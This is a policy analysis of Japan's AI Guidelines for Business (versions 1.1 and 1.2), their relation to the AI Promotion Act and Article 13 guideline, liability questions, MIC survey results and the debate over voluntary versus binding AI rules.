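The ministries refer developers to a guide on red teaming methods, which Japan's AI Safety Institute published in September 2024. They do not specify how independent the outside testers should be, what result is good enough, or when a developer should hold back a release. A developer that tests for a weekend and one that tests for months could therefore both follow item I. The ministries note that some countries are considering safety evaluations of advanced AI before release, and say that companies operating across borders should follow local law.

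### What version 1.1 updated

The twelve items and the additions from the code of conduct were already in version 1.0. The ministries' marked-up copy shows hardly any change to them beyond a new link to the red-teaming guide.

The main update concerns how developers report on their conduct. The previous edition mentioned only that G7 leaders, at their Apulia summit in June 2024, had confirmed plans for a reporting framework to monitor the code. Version 1.1 records that the G7 agreed on the framework in December 2024 and that it opened in February 2025 in cooperation with the OECD. Developers of advanced AI use it to check their own compliance with the code and report on it voluntarily. The ministries expect developers that comply with the code to take part.

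### "Should comply" and the value of self-reports

The guidelines use the phrase "should comply" for the Hiroshima commitments, which is unusual in voluntary guidance. The ministries also use the Japanese verb, *junshu suru*, for obeying laws, while they describe many other requests more weakly as "important", "expected" or "encouraged". The wording indicates how seriously the ministries take the Hiroshima commitments, but it does not create a legal duty.

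If a provider's contract with a developer required the developer to follow the code of conduct, the provider could treat a failure to test as a breach. The contract would need to specify which tests the developer must run, because item I is general, and which edition of the code applies, because the G7 intends to revise it as the technology develops.

Reporting puts a different kind of pressure on developers, because customers, researchers and journalists can compare what a company publishes about its tests, policies and security with other companies' reports or with what the company later does. A developer that reported regular outside testing would find it awkward to admit after an accident that it had done none.

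The company writes the report itself, so a reader may learn that outside specialists tested a model but not whether they had enough time or whether the company fixed the problems they found. A careful report also doesn't show that the company develops its models carefully, and a developer that files no report may still have good safeguards.

The ministries (MIC and METI) advise companies to have their internal AI controls evaluated by someone with relevant expertise who neither designed nor runs them, such as an internal audit department or an outside auditor. In one hypothetical example, a company notes that people who audit their own work tend to be lenient, so it has a separate auditor review the findings. Version 1.1 includes no similar check on the reports that developers make under the Hiroshima Process.

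## How the guidelines relate to the AI Promotion Act

The AI Promotion Act gives the business guidelines no legal force. None of its articles refers to them by name, and a company does not break the Act merely by ignoring them. The Act still matters to anyone who uses the guidelines, because it obliges businesses to cooperate with government measures on AI. It also calls for a separate guideline from the central government, here called the Article 13 guideline.

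### From the interim report to the Act

The ministries published version 1.1 between the bill's submission and its passage:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | The AI Strategy Council and a government study group on AI legislation publish their interim report |
| 28 February 2025 | The cabinet approves the bill and submits it to the Diet, Japan's parliament |
| 28 March 2025 | MIC and METI publish version 1.1 |
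| 28 May 2025 | The Diet passes the Act |
| 4 June 2025 | The government promulgates the Act, and most of it takes effect |
| 1 September 2025 | The remaining chapters take effect |
| 19 December 2025 | The government adopts the Article 13 guideline |
| 31 March 2026 | MIC and METI publish version 1.2 |

The AI Promotion Act's dates of passage and entry into force are easy to confuse. MIC's *令和７年度の活動について* (2026), a set of slides for a committee meeting, gives both. Most provisions took effect on promulgation, but the chapters on a national AI plan and on the AI Strategic Headquarters, a body of cabinet ministers, could take effect up to three months later, which explains the gap before September. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025) provides the statute in English.

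The interim report shaped what the Act does. According to the law firm One Asia Lawyers' *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026), the report recommended a legal basis for issuing guidelines and investigating how people use AI, both of which the government was already doing informally. It also noted that existing laws covered many serious risks, including those to trade secrets, copyright and privacy.

In version 1.1, MIC and METI mention the report only in footnote 9, which gives its date and a link. A company reading the guidelines in April 2025 would have had to follow the link to learn what kind of law might be coming.

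### What the Act requires of businesses

Article 7 of the Act applies to anyone who develops or provides AI-based products or services, or who uses AI in business, so it covers all three roles in the guidelines. These businesses should try to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries. They must cooperate with the AI measures of national and local government.

There has been some debate over whether Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate or only to try. At a meeting on 12 March 2026, Hirano noted that the government had told the Diet the article was only a duty to make an effort (MIC, *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第30回) 合同会議 議事概要*, 2026). Hirano thought the wording was clearly stronger than that, because research institutes and citizens need only try to cooperate. The government had said the wording was stronger for businesses because their role is important.

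The Act has no express rule on companies abroad. According to One Asia Lawyers, the responsible minister told the Diet in April 2025 that the Act would apply to foreign businesses that serve people or companies in Japan.

Under Article 16, the government is to collect information on AI, analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use has infringed people's rights, and consider countermeasures. It is then to give businesses and others guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". The article does not give officials power to enter a company's premises, seize its records or order it to withdraw a product. Article 25 also allows the AI Strategic Headquarters to ask private parties for cooperation when it finds this particularly necessary.

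The Act contains no fines or other penalties. A company that refused to answer officials' questions would fail in its duty under Article 7, but the Act provides only for further guidance, advice or similar measures in response. One Asia Lawyers cites press reports that the government was considering publishing the names of businesses in some cases. Being named could harm a company that depends on public trust more than a small fine would.

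### Whether the duty to cooperate makes the guidelines binding

A lawyer could try to argue that the Act requires businesses to follow the AI Guidelines for Business. Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with government measures, and Article 13 makes guidelines one of those measures. The Article 13 guideline asks businesses to draw on international norms, technical standards and "various guidelines". In its slides, MIC marks this passage as relevant to the AI Guidelines for Business.

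The argument fails because the Article 13 guideline is voluntary too. It sets no single definition or absolute standard of appropriate conduct and leaves each organisation to decide what suits its own AI and its role in society. A company can hardly breach a duty to cooperate by making a choice the government left to it. Even if a court disagreed, the company would face no penalty under the Act.

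The guidelines are not law, but they have gained influence. Hirano told the MIC meeting that the Act had made them more important as norms, because they play a major part in the system under Article 13. Fuseda, who heads the ministry's international strategy bureau, agreed that they now carried more weight as rules. That weight could affect what courts and customers expect of a company.

### How the two guidelines differ

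The similar names invite confusion. The Article 13 guideline is the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025). It differs from the business guidelines as follows:

| | Article 13 guideline | AI Guidelines for Business |
|---|---|---|
| Author | AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and all other cabinet ministers | MIC and METI |
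| Legal basis | Article 13 of the Act | None in the Act |
| Audience | National and local government, research institutes, businesses and citizens | AI developers, AI providers and AI business users |
| Content | Ten elements, four general policies, and priorities for the different groups | Ten principles, tasks for each role, a governance cycle, examples and a checklist |
| Legally binding | No | No |

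Article 13 requires the government's guideline to follow the purport of international norms, and the Hiroshima Process is one of its main references. Its ten elements cover the same subjects as the ten common guiding principles, so a company that has organised its policy around the principles need not start again. One Asia Lawyers summarise the five priorities for research institutes and businesses:

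- They should run AI governance across the whole life of a system, with senior managers involved.
- They should explain, within reason, where training data came from, and tell users about the system's limits and prohibited uses.
- They should assess the danger of criminal misuse, and try to develop ways of identifying AI-generated content.
- They should plan how to limit damage and restore service after a failure.
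- They should keep in contact with the people and companies whose data they use. The most influential businesses should also look for ways to share profits with rights holders.

None of the ten principles is specifically about continuity planning or profit-sharing, so a company that works only from the principles' headings could miss both. The law firm suggests taking the general direction from the Act and the Article 13 guideline, and using the business guidelines to work out the details. This is sensible for most companies, since five priorities are easier to present to a board than the ministries' two volumes.

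The government drew up its guideline quickly. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針（案）に関する御意見の募集について* (2025) invited public comments on the full draft from 5 to 11 December. The AI Strategic Headquarters' minutes (2025) show that ministers adopted the guideline eight days after comments closed, in a ten-minute meeting that also dealt with the national AI plan.

To make the document known outside the technology industry, the health ministry sent the Japan Hospital Association a notice in March 2026, *「人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針」の周知について（依頼）* (2026), asking it to inform its members. A hospital that uses AI to read scans is a business user under the ministries' guidelines and also comes under Article 7 of the Act.

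### How version 1.2 refers to the Act

MIC and METI added the Act to the preface of version 1.2. Their planning slides list it as one of four domestic developments to include, alongside guidance on local government, AI security and public procurement. The Article 13 guideline has no separate entry on that list, and its clearest link to the AI Guidelines for Business is a note in MIC's own slides.

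The Act did not change what the ministries ask of businesses. Their English summary, *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026), still asks businesses to act voluntarily and to treat the guidelines as one reference among others. In August 2026, One Asia Lawyers still described the guidelines as non-binding.

### If a company ignores the guidelines and its AI causes harm

Suppose a company that rents out home-care equipment puts a chatbot on its website. The company connects an outside developer's language model to customer files, product manuals and a publisher's nursing handbook. Nobody at the company reads the guidelines or tests the chatbot. The chatbot gives a customer the wrong instructions for locking a patient hoist, and the patient falls. It also shows one customer another customer's health details and reproduces whole pages of the handbook.

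Under the Act, the government could analyse the case and advise the company, which would have to cooperate. The government could not use the Act to fine the company or shut down the chatbot, and the Act provides no compensation for the patient. One Asia Lawyers recommend that companies decide beforehand which department will handle official inquiries and how staff should report a serious incident to senior managers.

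Other laws would matter more. The Act on the Protection of Personal Information would cover the leak of health details, and the publisher could bring a copyright claim over the handbook. Version 1.1 refers readers to the Agency for Cultural Affairs' papers on AI and copyright, and a company that had read them might have asked the publisher for permission first.

The guidelines could have more effect on the patient's claim, which would depend largely on negligence. At the MIC meeting, Kozuka, a law professor at Gakushuin University, said a court would ask what steps a developer had taken. A developer that had followed steps society accepts as proper should not be found negligent, and Kozuka thought the guidelines could set out those steps. The same applied in part to providers, such as the equipment company.

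Hirano added that Japan's Civil Code does not define negligence, so courts judge it by the general rules of society. They use a similar standard under the Product Liability Act to decide whether a product was as safe as people can ordinarily expect. If businesses widely follow the guidelines, the guidelines could become part of that standard.

The patient's lawyer could therefore point out that the guidelines recommend testing and that the company did none. This would be evidence of carelessness, but the lawyer would still have to show that testing would probably have found the error and that the wrong instructions caused the fall. A company that had followed the guidelines would have a better defence but could still be liable, as Yamano's reply to Hayashi a year earlier had implied. Hirano acknowledged that courts have decided few cases on AI, so lawyers will have to argue by analogy with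 older ones.

METI has since published a more specific handbook on civil liability, dated 9 April 2026, which explains how existing law applies when AI harms someone. According to One Asia Lawyers, METI distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that people rely on in place of their own judgement. The chatbot probably falls in the second group, because no employee checked its instructions before the customer followed them.

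The company could also face claims under its contracts. If its agreement with the developer required it to follow the guidelines or test the service before launch, the developer could claim breach of contract. MIC and METI also warn that a contract may forbid a use of data that the law allows. For example, if the publisher had supplied the handbook for staff training only, copying it into the chatbot's files could breach the agreement with the publisher, even before any customer saw a page.

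### How many businesses know and use the guidelines

The guidelines can become part of society's general rules only if enough businesses follow them. MIC has surveyed companies twice:

| | October 2024 | October–November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 80 | 120, from 112 companies |
| Industry associations surveyed | 3 | 5 |
| Knew of the guidelines | 79% | 81% |
| Had used them in AI governance work | Lower than in 2025 | 46% |

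In MIC's 2025 survey, 35% of respondents shared or used the guidelines across the whole company. Respondents most often used them to write internal rules, to tell colleagues which guidance to follow, and to identify their main risks. Some also consulted them when reviewing contracts, which is one way voluntary guidance can become binding. Of those who gave their role, 66 were business users, 38 were providers and 10 were developers.

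These figures probably overstate how far the guidelines have spread. Jitsuzumi told the MIC meeting that the ministry had mainly surveyed companies to which it regularly sends the guidelines. Jitsuzumi said all of these companies should be using them, so the results showed that the work was only half done. Fujimoto, an MIC official, agreed that awareness looked high because the ministry had gone through IT-related associations. The ministry hoped to include other industries the following year. It had also surveyed local governments, where awareness was lower.

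The comparison between years is also weak. A rise of two percentage points could easily be chance in samples this small, and MIC had added the AI Governance Association, whose members are especially likely to use the guidelines, to the second survey. Neither survey tested whether companies did what the guidelines recommend, so a company that had once copied a paragraph into its AI policy could truthfully answer that it had used them.

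Companies and committee members also told MIC that the guidelines were hard to adopt because they were too long, too abstract and hard to search. Some wanted to know where a company of their size should start. One comment was that businesses that comply should receive some benefit, since nothing compels them to. MIC has considered an award for good practice. METI has prepared a short user guide and MIC a chatbot. These should help people find the right passage, but they will not give reluctant companies a reason to use the guidelines.

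### The argument over voluntary and binding rules

MIC and METI defend voluntary rules mainly by arguing that technology moves faster than legislation and that detailed duties could slow innovation. In its English outline of the Act, the Cabinet Office argues that Japan lags in developing and using AI while many citizens worry about it, and that a law should therefore both promote innovation and reduce risks. Hirano told the MIC meeting that good protection against risk encourages people to use AI.

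The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group led by Mikitani Hiroshi, welcomed the voluntary principle in its comments on the Article 13 guideline, *「人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針（案）」に対する意見書* (2025). But it objected to the one-week consultation and asked for about a month. The objection was fair, because a government that relies on companies to act voluntarily needs to know what they can realistically do.

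According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan's AI Promotion Act*, the government signalled a preference for strong regulation in early 2024. The clearest support for binding rules in the Diet came in resolutions on the bill approved by the cabinet committees of both houses. The committees asked the government to consider regulation if new risks appeared that existing laws and guidelines could not handle, with stricter rules where the risk was greater. They also asked officials not to burden businesses with excessive investigations or demands for disclosure.

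The EU has gone much further than Japan, with an AI Act that imposes duties and fines. Supporters of Japan's approach can point out that in July 2026 the EU postponed many of its rules on high-risk AI until December 2027 or August 2028. But as One Asia Lawyers stress, the EU did not postpone its main transparency duties, which took effect on 2 August 2026. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Binding rules can therefore give companies a strong reason to comply even if they are hard to introduce on time.

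Existing law is a good answer to calls for regulation when the harm is visible. A patient injured in a fall knows about it and can sue. But a woman rejected by a biased hiring tool may never learn that software made the decision, or that it treated men differently. She is unlikely to sue, and the company is unlikely to lose business over a fault nobody has noticed. A duty to test such tools and report the results would help her more than a right to sue.

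Either kind of rule also depends on companies knowing where they use AI. Sakuma of the AI Governance Association told the MIC meeting about a survey of the association's members, in which 47 of 115 companies gave valid answers. About nine in ten respondents could not tell whether their outside partners and suppliers used AI. A legal duty would give companies a stronger reason to find out, but they would still need their suppliers' help.

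The Act already requires the government to review how the law is working and to take further measures if necessary. In its second national AI plan, which the cabinet approved on 14 July 2026, the government promised to keep the whole system, including the Act, under active review. It also plans to use its powers of investigation under Article 16 more flexibly. One Asia Lawyers sees the Act as a basis for stricter regulation later. The plan only partly supports that reading, since a review could also lead to better guidelines or no new duties.
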